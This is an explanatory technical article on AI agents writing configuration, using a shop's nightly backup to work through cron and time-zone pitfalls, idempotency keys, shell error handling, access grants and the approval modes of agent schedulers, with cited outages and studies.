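# Configuration and access permissions written by AI agents: errors, templates, formal checks and human review

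## What agents configure and how a setting takes effect

Configuration is the group of settings, kept apart from a program's code, that determine how the program runs, when it runs and what it may access. People can change these settings without rewriting the program. In a backup program, for example, the code copies files, while the configuration sets the time of the copy, its destination and the program's permission to open that destination. Engineers have long written such settings by hand, and AI agents now write them too. An agent here means an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a cloud service, instead of only answering in text.

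An agent given a routine job usually has to write a schedule, a failure path and an access grant. The schedule sets when the job starts, the failure path sets what the job does if a step fails, and the access grant lets a named person, program or agent take certain actions on certain resources. Each may be only a line or two long. HashiCorp makes Terraform, a tool for describing cloud systems in text files. The company argues that coding agents have moved the hard part of the work from writing configuration to verifying it and applying it safely, according to InfoQ's *HCP Terraform Positions Itself as the Control Plane for AI-Driven Infrastructure* (2026). HashiCorp has a stake in this claim because it sells tools for verifying configuration.

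### A nightly backup

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent: "Every night at 2:30 New York time, copy the day's orders to the backup store, and tell finance if it fails."

The agent begins with a cron expression, `30 7 * * *`. Cron is the standard scheduler on Unix-like systems, and its expressions have five fields: minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. An asterisk means "every", so this expression starts the job at 7:30 each day by the server's clock. That clock is set to UTC, the reference time for the world's time zones, so in January the job starts at 2:30 a.m. New York time.

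Next the agent writes a rule that lets the job perform every storage action on all stores matching `orders-*`, meaning any store whose name begins with "orders-". Finally, it writes a short script that exports the day's orders to a file, uploads the file to the backup store and emails finance.

The owner tests the job once, in January, and finds the file in the backup store. The cron line, the grant and the script each contain an error that this test does not reveal.

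### Where such settings live

The server and the stores in this example may themselves be defined in text files, an approach called infrastructure as code. Engineers describe servers, networks, storage and permissions in these files, and a tool such as Terraform or Pulumi compares the files with what exists and changes whatever differs. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) describes the approach as treating configuration like software, so that teams can track its versions and test it automatically. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server is now generally available* describes how an AI assistant can now look up a company's approved building blocks, write Terraform code from them and explain the planned changes in plain language before anyone approves them.

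A policy language is a notation for access rules, which state who may take which action on which resource, and under what conditions. One example is Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the general release, in March 2026, of a service that turns plain-English rules into Cedar. A gateway between the agents and their tools then checks every request against the rules. The service also accepts a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can depend on what happened earlier in the same session. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a transfer that needs prior approval.

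An agent scheduler works like cron, but at the set times it starts an AI agent instead of a fixed program. It stores a prompt, and the agent works out how to carry it out anew on each run. Microsoft's *Scheduled Tasks* describes the scheduler in Azure SRE Agent, a cloud operations product. The user writes the task in ordinary language and either picks a frequency or enters a cron expression. The agent then runs even when the user is offline. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes have schedulers too.

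### Why a small error can do damage late

A setting stays in effect, so a mistake in it can repeat. The cron line starts the script 365 times a year, and a flaw in the script causes harm whenever the conditions for it recur. If the owner had instead asked for one copy of one day's orders, a mistake would have happened once, with the owner looking at the result. Configuration can also affect many machines. At Intercontinental Exchange, a large American company, infrastructure-as-code scripts manage 75% of 20,000 servers, according to earlier research cited in *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025).

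Some errors have no effect for days or weeks. In *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016) studied what they call latent configuration errors, which are wrong values in settings that a program neither uses nor checks when it starts. In one case, someone had configured Squid, a program that relays web traffic, with the path of a helper program that did not exist. Squid needed the path only when it rotated its logs days later. It then hung for more than seven hours, and the diagnosis took 48 hours.

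Latent errors made up 47.6% of the configuration problems that customers reported to one large storage company, but 75% of the high-severity ones. Settings for backup, recovery and failover (the switch to a spare machine) are especially prone to latent errors because they sit unused until something else has broken. Xu and colleagues also read the source code of six widely used systems and found that between 4.7% and 38.6% of such settings had no early check. These numbers are a decade old and predate agents, and the severity figures come from a single anonymous company. But a mistake in an unused setting stays hidden in the same way whether a person or an agent wrote it.

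In a more recent case at Cloudflare, a configuration change on 6 June 2025 for a service not yet in use wrongly included the addresses of 1.1.1.1, the company's public DNS resolver, which looks up the network addresses behind website names. Traffic did not change, so no alert fired. On 14 July a second change added a test location to the unused service and triggered a worldwide refresh of the network's configuration. The resolver was then unreachable for 62 minutes, as Cloudflare (2025) reported the next day. Several engineers had reviewed the release, but the older of Cloudflare's two configuration systems had no way to try a change in a few data centres first.

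An alert may be the only monitoring a job has at night, and the record of the run may not help much. In Claude Code's cloud scheduler, "Succeeded" means that the session ended without a reported failure. Anthropic warns that the label does not show whether Claude completed the work; blocked network requests and missing tools appear only in the transcript.

The job also needs permission to act when its owner is away. It often gets its own identity, an account for a program, which may have more access than the person who requested the job. In Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of machines, anyone who may create a workload in a namespace (a named section of the system) can run it under any service account there. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* therefore treats the right to create workloads as an implicit grant of all those accounts' access. Azure SRE Agent also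 has a standing identity, which it uses for both scheduled runs and chats. If that identity lacks a permission, the agent can request an administrator's credentials for the task, according to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*. In Microsoft's example, an engineer who has no right to approve the change asks for a fix, the agent drafts a plan, a manager approves it, and the agent carries it out under its own identity.

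Claude Code's cloud tasks act as the user, so their code changes and messages carry the user's name. Each task gets access, including write access, to every outside service the user has connected, unless the user removes it. The task therefore has no more authority than the user, but it may have much more than it needs.

### From request to effect

Five steps separate the owner's request from a file in the backup store. The agent drafts the setting, a tool parses it, a person or a program approves it, a system applies it, and the setting persists.

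An agent drafting a setting has to turn a loose request into exact values, many of which the request does not contain. The shop's owner, for example, never listed the storage actions that a backup needs. The developer of a phone app can decide in advance what access it needs, because the app has a fixed purpose and code that others can examine. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has neither. Its task is given in ordinary language, and the next message may change it. In their example, a user asks an agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a site that hosts software projects). The agent should be able to reach that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different access. The paper lists predicting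 such limits from a request among the open research problems.

A tool then parses the draft, rejecting malformed text and interpreting the rest. Tools can interpret the same text differently. In a Claude Code session on the user's own machine, `0 9 * * *` means 9 a.m. local time, as Anthropic notes, whereas the cloud version reads a bare five-field expression in UTC. Kubernetes uses its controlling program's local time zone when a schedule doesn't specify one. An agent that follows one tool's convention in another tool's file writes a valid line that starts the job at the wrong hour.

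Approval may come from a person, from an automatic rule or from nobody. Microsoft's *Run Modes* distinguishes Review mode, in which Azure SRE Agent waits for an administrator to approve an action, from Autonomous mode, in which it acts and reports afterwards. New agents start in Review mode, but scheduled tasks start in Autonomous mode, so the looser default applies to work that may run when no one is there. Review mode holds back only operations on Azure's infrastructure, so an agent running the nightly backup might wait for permission to run a storage command but still email finance without approval, unless the administrator adds a separate rule for the email tool. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, Codex runs scheduled tasks without asking for approval wherever the organisation's policy allows this, though a sandbox can still restrict which files and networks they reach.

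After approval, the setting has to enter a running system. In Hermes, the agent creates a job through a scheduling tool, and the software saves a record of the job's prompt, schedule and next start time to a file. By default, a loop checks that file every 60 seconds and starts any job that is due. According to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, each run opens a new session without the earlier conversation and cannot ask clarifying questions. The run can therefore use what the owner explained when requesting the job only if the agent wrote it into the record or into its own lasting memory.

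Once a setting takes effect, it usually stays. AWS deletes generated policy drafts after seven days, but a policy created from a draft has no such expiry, according to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*. In Azure SRE Agent, a standard user who creates a task through the programming interface cannot give it more autonomy than the agent has overall. Microsoft enforces that limit only at creation, so the task keeps its mode even if an administrator later tightens the agent's. In Claude Code, recurring tasks inside a local session delete themselves after seven days, which Anthropic says is meant to limit how long a forgotten loop can run. The shop's cron line, however, will run until someone removes it.

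### Who puts the setting in force

Agents can write configuration in ways that carry very different risks. In the least risky, an agent drafts a setting and a person applies it. Pulumi says its agents can propose a code change in a pull request, which the team then reviews and deploys. A drafting tool doesn't need to contain an AI model. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026) describes a program that uses fixed analysis to derive a first access policy from planned infrastructure, for people to refine. A wrong draft does no harm until someone accepts it, so research that grades generated configuration, such as the 458 Terraform tasks in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, measures how drafts go wrong but cannot measure how often errors reach a running system.

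An agent can also apply a setting to another program. The nightly backup is an example if the agent itself installs the cron line and the grant. The difference between drafting a setting and applying it may be a single menu option. In Review mode, the user of Pulumi's agent Neo approves the plan, the preview of its effects and the pull request. In Balanced mode the user approves only the operations that change or destroy something, and in Auto mode Neo runs without stopping, according to Pulumi's *Neo Gets Smarter*. InfoQ reports HashiCorp's principle for such work as the agent proposing a change and Terraform governing it. The agent should not be able to approve its own work, weaken the policies or acquire broad credentials.

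The situation is different when an agent sets its own schedule or access, because it then has to follow a rule it wrote itself. Agents already routinely set their own schedules. According to Anthropic, if a user asks Claude Code to repeat a task without giving an interval, Claude picks a delay of between one minute and one hour after each round. OpenAI's Codex can create and change its own recurring tasks from an ordinary conversation, and so can skills, which are reusable sets of instructions. Nous Research disables the scheduling tool during scheduled runs so that a job cannot use it to create more jobs.

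The backup would be a case of this kind if the owner had asked the agent itself to run it every night, and the agent had written the storage grant for its own later runs. The grant would then let an AI model that decides each night what to do, rather than only a short script with fixed steps, take any storage action on `orders-*`.

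## Schedules: clock time, time zones and repeated runs

The shop's backup starts at 2:30 a.m. New York time in January, as the owner asked. From 14 March 2027 the same cron line will start it at 3:30 a.m., because New York's clocks move forward an hour that day while the server's clock stays on UTC.

### Instants, civil times and intervals

An instant is a single moment, the same for everyone, such as 07:30 UTC on 14 March 2027. A civil time is the time local clocks show, such as 2:30 a.m. in New York. A scheduler also needs the date and the local rules for changing the clocks to find the matching instant. An interval is a length of time, such as 24 hours, and it determines when a job starts only after someone chooses when to begin counting.

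The owner asked for a local time ("every night at 2:30"), but the agent scheduled the job for a fixed UTC time (07:30 each day). The January test could not reveal the difference, because the two schedules coincide all winter. Writing "every 24 hours" would have produced yet another schedule. In Hermes, "every 2h" means every two hours from now, according to Nous Research's *Cron Troubleshooting*, so a backup created at 4:10 p.m. to run "every 24 hours" would run in the afternoon. If a scheduler counts from the last run instead, one late start also delays all the later ones.

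The choice also affects which orders the job copies. If the script exports "the last 24 hours" at the same New York time each night, it will copy one hour of orders twice in March, when the clock change makes one day 23 hours long, and miss an hour in November, when one day has 25. Running the job at a fixed UTC time avoids this error because the runs stay exactly 24 hours apart.

### How cron's five fields work

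Cron checks its list of jobs once a minute and starts those whose fields match the current time. The minute, hour and month must all match. If the day of the month and the day of the week are both set to something other than an asterisk, only one of them has to match, according to Vixie's *crontab(5)* (2012), the manual page for cronie, the version of cron in Red Hat Enterprise Linux.

Someone who wants a job to run at 2:30 on Friday the 13th might write `30 2 13 * 5`, where 5 stands for Friday. Cron would run that job on every 13th and also on every Friday. The year 2027 has one Friday the 13th, in August, but cron would run the job 64 times, on 53 Fridays and the 11 other 13ths. A correct version uses `30 2 13 * *` and starts the command with a test that stops it unless today is Friday.

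Kubernetes follows the same rule, and its *scheduled jobs* gives the example `0 0 13 * 5`, which runs every Friday and every 13th. But *go cron*, a scheduling library for the Go programming language, requires both day fields to match unless the programmer turns on an option. The same five fields can therefore produce 64 runs a year in one program and only one in another.

Steps can also be surprising. In the hour field, `*/2` means every second hour, but cron applies the step within each calendar day, so `*/23` starts the job at midnight and 11 p.m. rather than every 23 hours. Likewise, `*/35` in the minute field starts the job twice an hour, at 0 and 35 minutes past. For a job that should run every 23 hours, *crontab(5)* suggests starting it hourly and having the command check whether the number of hours since a fixed date is divisible by 23.

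In the command that follows the five fields, cron turns an unescaped percent sign into a line break and passes everything after the first percent sign to the command as input. An agent adding the date to a file name may well write `date +%F`, which works when the agent tries it in a terminal but breaks when cron runs it. Cronie can check a file's syntax before installing it, but `30 2 13 * 5` and `*/23` are both valid, so a syntax check should pass them.

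### Two nights in 2027

The agent could follow the owner's request more closely by setting the job's time zone to New York's. In cronie, the line `CRON_TZ=America/New_York` above the job does this. Kubernetes' *CronJob* describes a separate `timeZone` field. Kubernetes rejects a schedule that contains `CRON_TZ`, so an agent that uses cronie's syntax there at least gets an error message.

With the time zone set, the expression becomes `30 2 * * *`, and the job starts at 2:30 in both summer and winter, except on 14 March. At 2:00 that morning, New York's clocks jump to 3:00, so 2:30 does not exist. Moving the job to 1:30 avoids this gap, but on 7 November the clocks go back from 2:00 to 1:00, so 1:30 occurs twice, at 05:30 UTC and 06:30 UTC.

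| Date in 2027 | `30 7 * * *` in UTC | `30 2 * * *` in New York | `30 1 * * *` in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | 2:30 a.m. | 2:30 a.m. | 1:30 a.m. |
| 14 March | 3:30 a.m. | does not exist | 1:30 a.m. |
| 6 November | 3:30 a.m. | 2:30 a.m. | 1:30 a.m. |
| 7 November | 2:30 a.m. | 2:30 a.m. | 1:30 a.m., twice |

All times in the table are New York times. The dates assume that the United States keeps its present rule, under which clocks change on the second Sunday in March and the first Sunday in November. Schedulers take such rules from a time zone database. An outdated copy can produce wrong start times, a risk listed in Kubernetes' *KEP-3140*, the proposal for the time zone field. The developers considered a fixed offset from UTC but chose zone names because they are easier for users. A zone name is also more accurate for New York, which is five hours behind UTC only in winter.

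### What schedulers do with skipped and repeated hours

Whether a 2:30 job runs on 14 March depends on the program that schedules it, and the documentation may not make the behaviour clear. Cronie's two manual pages contradict each other. According to *crontab(5)*, a time that does not exist never matches, so the job does not run, and a time that occurs twice starts the job twice. According to Vixie, Mašláňová and colleagues' *cron(8)* (2013), cron runs skipped jobs immediately after the clock change and avoids running a job twice when its time repeats. This applies only when the clock changes by less than three hours and the job runs at a specific time or less often than hourly.

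Red Hat has published support cases about both faults in cronie 1.4.4. *Why cronie fails to run job scheduled during hour transition* describes jobs set for 2:00 to 2:59 that did not run. *Why cron job run multiple times instead of running once* describes a job that ran several times after a clock change. Because cronie 1.4.4 is an old release, these cases don't show which page is right about the current one.

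Debian's cron has a clearer rule. It runs skipped jobs soon after the clocks change and does not rerun repeated ones, according to the manual text quoted in Healthchecks.io's *How Debian Cron Handles DST Transitions*. The rule does not apply to jobs with an asterisk in the hour or minute field. Gieben, an Ubuntu user with an earlier version, reported in *daylight saving time messes up cron* that backups scheduled between 2:00 and 3:00 at night did not run when the clocks went forward. Debian and Ubuntu have since released fixes.

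Newer software can bring the old behaviour back. A job at the bank Monzo, set for 2:00 a.m. US Pacific time, did not run on 9 March 2025. *Don't skip crons when time jumps forward due to DST* (rdingwall, 2025), which proposes a change, explains that the cause was robfig/cron, a widely copied Go library that skips jobs in the missing hour. The library's documentation, which Debian distributes, contains a warning about this. By contrast, *go cron* runs skipped jobs right after the change and runs repeated ones only the first time. Kubernetes' page on CronJob covers time zones but not clock changes, so a team that needs a job in the missing or repeated hour should test it on both changeover dates.

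The same option letter can mean different things in different versions of cron, so an agent that knows one version can misconfigure another. According to a BSD manual hosted by DragonFly BSD, starting cron with `-s` turns on its special handling of clock changes. In cronie, `-s` sends job output to the system log. In NetBSD, `-s` in front of a job's command prevents two copies of that job from running at once.

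### Late, missed and overlapping runs

Server downtime can disrupt a schedule on any night, whereas clock changes affect only two nights a year. A scheduler that only compares its jobs with the current minute will not start a 7:30 job if the server is down until 7:40. Other schedulers try to run missed jobs later, so someone has to decide how late a job can still start.

In Kubernetes, a starting deadline sets this limit. For a backup that runs twice a day, the Kubernetes documentation suggests allowing a start up to eight hours late, after which it is better to wait for the next run. There is no deadline by default, so if the shop's owner suspended the backup overnight and resumed it at noon, Kubernetes would start the missed run at once, in the middle of the trading day. A very short deadline is worse. Kubernetes checks its schedules every 10 seconds, so if an agent sets a 5-second deadline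 to keep a job punctual, the job may never start.

A frequent job can also fail to resume after an outage, because Kubernetes logs an error instead of starting a job that has missed more than 100 start times. In the documentation's example, a job runs every minute and the scheduler is down from 8:29 to 10:21. Without a deadline, the job does not resume. With a deadline of 200 seconds, Kubernetes counts only the misses in the last 200 seconds, finds three, and starts the job at 10:22.

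Runs overlap when one is still going as the next falls due. In *Avoid 2:00 and 3:00 am cron jobs* (2013), End Point Dev wished for a scheduler as common as cron that would prevent this. Kubernetes offers three policies for overlapping runs: "Allow", the default, lets both continue, "Forbid" skips the new run, and "Replace" stops the old run and starts the new one. For the backup, "Forbid" is the safer choice, since "Replace" could stop an upload halfway. The policy applies only within one CronJob, so if an agent creates a second CronJob for the same backup instead of editing the first, the two can still overlap.

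Agent schedulers handle time zones and repeated runs differently. Cloudflare's Think, a framework for building agents, accepts phrases such as "every day at 08:00 in Europe/London" and requires a time zone for any clock time, either in the phrase or as a default. If a run is late, Think performs it once, then waits for the next scheduled time without making up earlier missed runs. Hermes uses the machine's local time zone. According to Nous Research, it may silently treat a badly formatted schedule as a one-time job. Hermes runs jobs that are due at the same time one after another, and a lock prevents its checks for due jobs from overlapping. If someone accidentally runs two copies of the Hermes gateway, the program that starts scheduled jobs, the copies may compete for that lock and delay or skip jobs.

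These rules do not prevent every surprise. Latent Operator's *When Your Agent's Alarm Clock Breaks* describes an agent framework user's morning briefing that was set for 7 a.m. but arrived at 10 p.m. US Central time, along with two news digests, shortly after the spring clock change. When the user restarted the scheduler, it sent the briefing again. The post attributes the late messages to a fault at midnight UTC, but that was 7 p.m. Central, three hours before they arrived, so the cause remains unknown.

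### Idempotency keys

Kubernetes may occasionally create two jobs for one scheduled time, or none, so its documentation advises users to make jobs idempotent, meaning that the result is the same whether a job runs once or several times. Charging a customer's card is not idempotent, because a second run charges the customer again. Copying the orders of 6 November to a file named after that date is idempotent if the orders have not changed, because the second copy replaces the first with the same content.

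An idempotency key can protect a job of the second kind. The key is a short text that identifies one piece of work, such as `orders-2027-11-06`. Before doing anything else, each run tries to insert the key into a database table that accepts each key only once. The first run succeeds and continues, while a second run fails to insert the key and stops. The check and the insertion must be one operation, because otherwise two overlapping runs could both check before either had inserted the key, and both would continue.

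If a run inserts its key and then crashes, the key blocks the retry as well. The table therefore also needs to record whether the work has finished and how long another run must wait before taking over. Even then, if a run charges the card but crashes before recording the charge, the retry could charge the card again unless the payment service checks the same key.

The key also has to identify the scheduled run. Cloudflare delivers each scheduled run at least once, so it may deliver one twice, and it gives the program's handler a key for recognising the repeat. Its sample code uses this key as the ID of the longer process that the handler starts. Since version 1.32, Kubernetes has attached the originally scheduled time to each job, so the program can tell which night a late run belongs to.

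A key made from the scheduled instant would let the 1:30 New York backup do its work twice on 7 November, because the two runs are scheduled for 05:30 and 06:30 UTC and would get different keys. A key made from the date of the orders is the same for both runs, so the second run stops. No key can help with a run that never starts; detecting that requires an alert for missing runs.

An agent that follows a stored prompt each night needs the same protection. Putting the check in the prompt is a weak safeguard because the model has to perform it correctly on every run. Cloudflare recommends moving a recurring job into a coded workflow when its steps matter. The code can then check the key before the model starts.

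### How well models reason about civil time

The agent converted 2:30 correctly for January and then treated the result as permanent. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces CivilTime-Bench, a test of how well language models handle such calculations. The paper's title refers to the spring clock change, when one minute after 1:59 a.m. is 3:00 a.m.

The test has 10,000 evaluation questions that a program generated and another 500 that are more realistic, which GPT-5 Pro wrote and three people checked. These 500 cover topics such as meetings, billing deadlines and logs, and 50 of them deal with skipped hours. A model must answer in one of five forms: a date or week, a single time with its offset from UTC, a pair of times for an hour that repeats, an interval, or the word ABSTAIN if no valid time exists. The main score counts only exact matches, so an answer that is a minute off is marked wrong.

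On the 500 realistic questions, GPT-5-nano scored 73.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 57.8%. Four small open models scored between 10.2% and 28.0%. The low scores are partly due to formatting, because the basic prompt did not explain the five forms. With that explanation added, the same four models scored between 13.2% and 45.0%. Phi-4, the best of them, then gave every answer in an acceptable form but got more than half wrong.

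The results on skipped hours are mixed. The paper reports that GPT-5-nano struggled with them in the realistic set, despite its good overall score. Gemma-2-9B, a much weaker model, answered 55.0% of the generated skipped-hour questions correctly after the longer prompt, compared with 26.8% of all generated questions. The generated questions on ambiguous times are a poor test of how models handle the repeated hour, because in 964 of 1,134 cases the answer key lists the same instant twice, so a model can score without identifying two different instants.

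Training on similar questions helped less than it first seemed to. Four open models trained on about 60,000 generated examples scored 74.6% to 86.6% on new questions from the same generator. The three with valid results on the realistic questions scored only 36.6% to 45.2% on those.

CivilTime-Bench tests small models without tools, and where possible the researchers limited answers to 128 tokens (short pieces of text), which leaves little room for reasoning. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a large model would do if it could reason at length and run code. An older test, *TCP* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that reasoning improves results considerably. *TCP* gave models 600 project dialogues and asked for the best schedule. GPT-4.1 solved 10.2% when it answered directly and 57.7% when told to reason step by step. The reasoning model o4-mini solved 81.4%, though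 time zones still caused errors. These models all date from 2025.

To find the causes of such errors, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025), in *Around the World in 24 Hours*, examined 200 wrong answers from Llama3-70B to questions like "What time will it be in Lima in five hours?", asked from another city. In 48.2% of them, the model used the wrong offset from UTC for at least one city. Another 25.3% came from mishandling daylight saving time, and in 22.3% the model had both offsets right but miscalculated the difference. Yet when the researchers asked for the time zones directly, the model gave 90.0% of them correctly. Stating the zones in the question raised its accuracy from about a third at best to 76.3%.

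Llama3-70B is now an old model, but the remedy still applies to configuration. If the schedule contains `30 2 * * *` and the zone `America/New_York`, the agent doesn't have to convert the time, because the scheduler gets the offset for each date from its time zone database. When a calculation is unavoidable, *When 1+1 ≠ 2* recommends using a tested calendar library instead of a model's own answer.

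Python's standard library accepts 2:30 a.m. on 14 March 2027 in New York without an error, even though the clocks skip that time. An agent can detect such times before it installs a schedule by converting each one to UTC and back. In this case the result is 3:30 a.m., and the difference shows that the original time does not exist. The agent can also list the schedule's start times for the next year and show the owner the two nights when the clocks change.

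### UTC or local time

Engineers often recommend UTC for every schedule. End Point Dev recommends it for servers wherever possible, because UTC has no clock changes and so never skips or repeats an hour. Latent Operator moved all the misfiring agent jobs to UTC. The advice is sound for work that machines do for other machines, such as rotating logs or checking a service every 15 minutes.

A UTC schedule is less suitable when people depend on the local hour. At 07:30 UTC, the shop's backup would start an hour later than the owner asked on 238 nights of 2027. That may be harmless for a backup, but a report due before a 9:00 meeting would arrive late all summer, and a job that closes the day's sales at midnight would close them at 1:00 a.m. Latent Operator accepts editing every job twice a year to prevent this, which replaces a rare scheduler fault with two chances a year for a person or an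 agent to forget.

UTC can also change which orders count as "the day's orders". In winter, a UTC day begins at 7 p.m. in New York. If the script gets yesterday's date from the server and copies the orders from that UTC day, an order placed at 8 p.m. on Monday goes into Tuesday's file. The owner would still find a file in the backup store every morning, as in the January test, and might not notice the error until the totals failed to match the shop's books.

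Another option is to keep local time and avoid the hours that clock changes skip or repeat. End Point Dev suggests scheduling nothing at 2:00 or 3:00 on Sunday mornings. This rule does not cover New York's repeated hour, 1:00 to 1:59, and the affected hours differ elsewhere. In some places the clocks change at midnight, so one day of the year may have no midnight.

For the shop, `30 3 * * *` with the zone `America/New_York` starts the backup exactly once every night, including both nights when the clocks change. The script should take the date of the orders from New York's calendar and use it in its idempotency key. This schedule is an hour later than the owner requested, so the agent should ask before installing it.

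## Failure paths: what a job does when a step goes wrong

The shop's owner also asked the agent to tell finance if the backup fails. The agent's script does the copying and the telling in one line, in which `$day` stands for the date of the orders:

```
export-orders "$day" | upload "orders-$day.csv" || email-finance "Backup failed"
```

The single bar is a pipe, which feeds the output of one command into the next. The double bar means "or else", so finance gets an email only if the part before it fails. Every command ends with an exit status, which is zero for success and any other number for failure. By default, the shell (the program that runs the script) uses only the last command's exit status as the status of the whole pipeline.

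Suppose the database password expires in May. The export stops with an error and produces nothing. The upload then stores an empty file under the right name and exits with status zero, so the pipeline counts as a success and finance isn't told. The test in January could not reveal this because the export worked that day.

### Handled errors, hidden errors and silent failures

Every job has a failure path, even if that path is to do nothing. A job handles an error when it detects the problem and responds suitably, for example by retrying, stopping or alerting someone. A system hides an error when one part detects it and another discards it. For example, the failed export returned a non-zero status, but the shell ignored it.

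A silent failure leaves no error, alert or other sign for anyone to notice. Hidden errors often lead to silent failures, but a job can also fail silently without any error. For example, if the server is off at the scheduled time, the command never runs, so it can't return an error.

Checks can also break, and someone has to decide in advance what the job does when that happens. A system that fails open carries on as if the check had passed, while one that fails closed stops. For a check on who may read customer data, failing closed is usually safer, although it also locks out legitimate users. The choice is less obvious for a check on the size of the backup file, because failing open might store a worthless file and failing closed might leave the shop with no copy of that day's orders. The script could instead store the doubtful file under a different name and alert finance. The owner's request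 does not specify what to do in either case, so the agent has to ask or guess.

### Repairing the script

A safer version has six lines. It relies on earlier lines to set the date, the file name and the address of a monitoring service.

```
set -euo pipefail
trap 'email-finance "Order backup for $day failed"' ERR
timeout 10m export-orders "$day" > "$file"
test "$(wc -l < "$file")" -gt 1
timeout 5m upload "$file" || { sleep 60; timeout 5m upload "$file"; }
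curl -fsS -m 30 "$success_url"
```

In the first line, `-e` stops the script when a command fails, `-u` stops it when it uses an unset variable, and `pipefail` makes a pipeline fail if any command in it fails. With `pipefail`, the original script would have sent finance the email, but the empty file would still have reached the store, because both commands in a pipeline run at the same time. The new script finishes the export before it starts the upload. It no longer contains a pipe, so `pipefail` matters only if someone adds one later.

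A strict script can also stop without an alert, so the second line sets a trap, a command that the shell runs when another command fails. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system in which strict settings caused a monitoring script to stop after it encountered a malformed character, and the script stayed down for seven days. Wu also found a watchdog whose alarm could not go off, because the shell does not apply such a trap inside functions unless the script sets `-E`.

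The `timeout` on the third line stops the export after ten minutes, which counts as a failure. A command that hangs never returns an exit status, so without a time limit the failure path would never run.

The fourth line counts the lines in the file and fails unless there are at least two, a header and one order. It catches an export that exits with status zero but finds no orders, perhaps because it queried the wrong date. It would raise a false alarm on a day with no sales. A better check would compare the number of orders in the file with the number in the database.

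If the upload fails, the fifth line waits a minute and tries once more. This helps with a brief network fault, but if a permission has been revoked, it only delays the alert. The upload is idempotent, so repeating it does no harm. Retries need a limit because a script that retries forever is hard to tell from one that has hung.

The last line sends a success signal to a monitoring service on another company's machines. That service alerts the owner if no signal arrives by a set time. The script's time limits add up to about 22 minutes, so a backup that starts at 3:30 should report by 4:00. This alert covers cases in which the script cannot raise an alarm itself, such as when the server is off or someone has deleted the cron line. If only the signal fails, finance gets a false alarm about a good backup, which is less harmful than missing a failed one.

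### The record of human-built systems

People made these mistakes long before agents wrote scripts. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 severe failures that users had reported in five widely used data systems. It classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of those, the software explicitly signalled a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. The developers had anticipated the error in all but one case.

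Many of the mistakes were simple. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the code ignored the error or only logged it. In one case, the database HBase was splitting an oversized table. It deleted the record of the old part, failed to create the new parts, logged "split failed" and carried on, losing the data. The developers fixed this by adding a retry. Another 8% of the failures came from code that shut down the whole cluster in response to a minor error, and 2% from handlers that still contained a "TODO" note. Yuan and colleagues concluded that simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

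The 92% figure suggests that error handling is a good place to look when a small fault has become a large outage. It does not show that developers handle most errors badly, because the sample leaves out all the errors that software handled correctly. The study also gives a reason not to treat a log entry as an alert. Explicit error messages appeared in 76% of the failures, but the median was 824 log messages per failure in the 73 failures that the researchers reproduced.

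Two large outages in 2025 began with configuration data that a program could not handle. Neither company attributes its outage to an AI agent.

At Cloudflare, a program generated a file every few minutes for the system that detects bots. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query used to generate the file began to return duplicate rows. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that the file normally listed about 60 features and that the software reading it had a limit of 200. The enlarged file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed because it did not handle the resulting error. The failure disrupted core traffic for about three hours. For part of that time, good and bad files alternated because engineers had updated only some of the database machines. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the team at first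 suspected an attack.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy, the software that routes customers' traffic. The new version failed by returning error pages. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots turned away real visitors, while customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing. The same default value can therefore amount to failing closed for one customer and be harmless to another. One of the planned repairs Prince lists is to check the configuration files Cloudflare generates as strictly as user input.

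Google's outage on 12 June involved a service that checks whether requests to its cloud are authorised and within quota. According to the company's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google had added a new quota check on 29 May without error handling for blank fields. The region-by-region release did not expose the fault because nothing ran the new code until a policy arrived that needed it. That policy contained blank fields and spread worldwide within seconds, causing the service to crash repeatedly.

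Engineers had switched the check off everywhere within 40 minutes, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because too many copies of the service restarted there at once and overloaded the database they all read. Google had not given them randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits longer after every failed attempt and adds a random delay so that the programs don't all retry together. A template that an agent copies into thousands of jobs needs this, though one shop's nightly retry hardly does.

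Google also plans to make the service fail open, so that requests still go through when a check breaks. For a quota check, this allows some overuse, but it would be dangerous for a check on who may read a customer's files.

### Error handling in code that agents write

Agents often leave error handling untested. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,882 proposed code changes from five coding agents. For the changes that projects had accepted and the researchers could run, it measured which added lines the tests executed. Tests missed 81.0% of the added lines in Python's error-handling blocks and 86.0% in Java's.

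The Java figure is based on only 43 lines. In Python, where the sample is much larger, tests also missed 63.1% of ordinary assignments, so error handling was only somewhat less well covered. The study has no human comparison group, and an untested handler may still be correct. But Yuan and colleagues found that testing error handlers could have prevented many of the worst failures.

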